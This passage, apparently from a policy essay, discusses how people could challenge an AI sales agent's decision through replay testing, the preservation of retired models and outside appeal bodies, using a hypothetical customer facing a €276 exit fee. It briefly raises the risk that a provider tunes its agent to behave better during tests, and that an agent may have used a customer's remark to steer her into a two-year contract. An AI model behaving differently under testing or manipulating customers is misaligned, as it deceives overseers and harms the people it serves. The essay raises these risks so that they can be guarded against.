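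With only 10 runs of each version, the margin would be about 38 points, and the result would be nearly useless. Stewart would limit each person to 50 queries so that nobody can work out a company's whole system by testing it. That is plenty for software that gives the same person the same score every time. For an agent whose replies vary, 50 queries allow 25 runs of each version, which give a margin of about 24 points. A limit for conversations should be higher, or an independent tester should do the runs.

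A different replay could test whether the provider's software used Ana's remark against her, which her transcript left open. The tester would delete the remark from turn 3 and leave the instructions unchanged. If the agent recommended the 24-month plan in 90 runs out of 100 with the remark and 88 without it, the remark probably made little difference. If the numbers were 90 and 50, the provider would have to explain why its agent recommends a plan with an exit fee more often to a customer who may move. Under Stewart's proposal, the affected person chooses what to change, so Ana could ask for this test even if the provider preferred another. However, Stewart would give people only aggregate information about recommendations and advertising, on the ground that their effects are smaller. A provider could try to put its sales agent in that category, although a recommendation that leads to a two-year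 contract is not trivial.

Like other simulations, these tests show only how the agent behaves. The reviewer has to decide from Ana's statement and behaviour what she would have done if she had known about the fee.

A replay also fails if the model no longer exists. Developers retire old models, and a provider that rents one can't keep it running itself. Running the test on the successor would show how a different agent behaves, perhaps a much better one. Stewart would require organisations to test the version that made the decision and notes that software for storing old versions is already standard. That is realistic for a bank that runs its own scoring model. A provider that rents its model could instead run common sales situations a few hundred times before each time the model changes and keep the results. It could also search its logs for customers who mentioned a move in the same month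 as Ana.

The provider has an incentive to make its agent behave better during a test, as some carmakers made their cars emit less during emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently. A replay is also too much work for one dispute over €276, since 200 runs take ten hours to grade if each needs three minutes. It makes more sense for a regulator or an outside body to do one replay and use it in every appeal about the same fault in the same agent.

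### Taking the appeal outside the company

If the provider rejects Ana's appeal, an independent body should review the same record, her statement and the provider's reasons. It needn't start over. The average of 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe suggests that such a body can work much faster than most courts, although a long chat usually takes longer to read than a social media post.

Platforms can refuse to carry out decisions made under Article 21, a weakness that a system for conversations shouldn't copy. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three organisations that monitor hate speech, and knows of only a handful that were carried out. The platforms rejected the others or didn't respond. Some users do get a result. TikTok followed a decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech, and Meta restored a Czech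 photographer's picture about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute.

For small sums, the outside body's decision could bind the provider unless it goes to court within a month. A provider would rarely do that over €276, so Ana would usually get her money if she won. The provider could still challenge a decision that affected its whole business. Ana should also be able to go to court if she loses, with the preserved record as evidence.

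Under the DSA, the platform generally pays the outside body's fee, and the user pays little or nothing. The same arrangement would give Ana's provider a reason to settle clear cases itself, since the fee could easily exceed a small refund. It also creates a risk of bias, because users choose the body and may prefer one that usually agrees with them, which gives bodies an incentive to favor users. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning cases at random.
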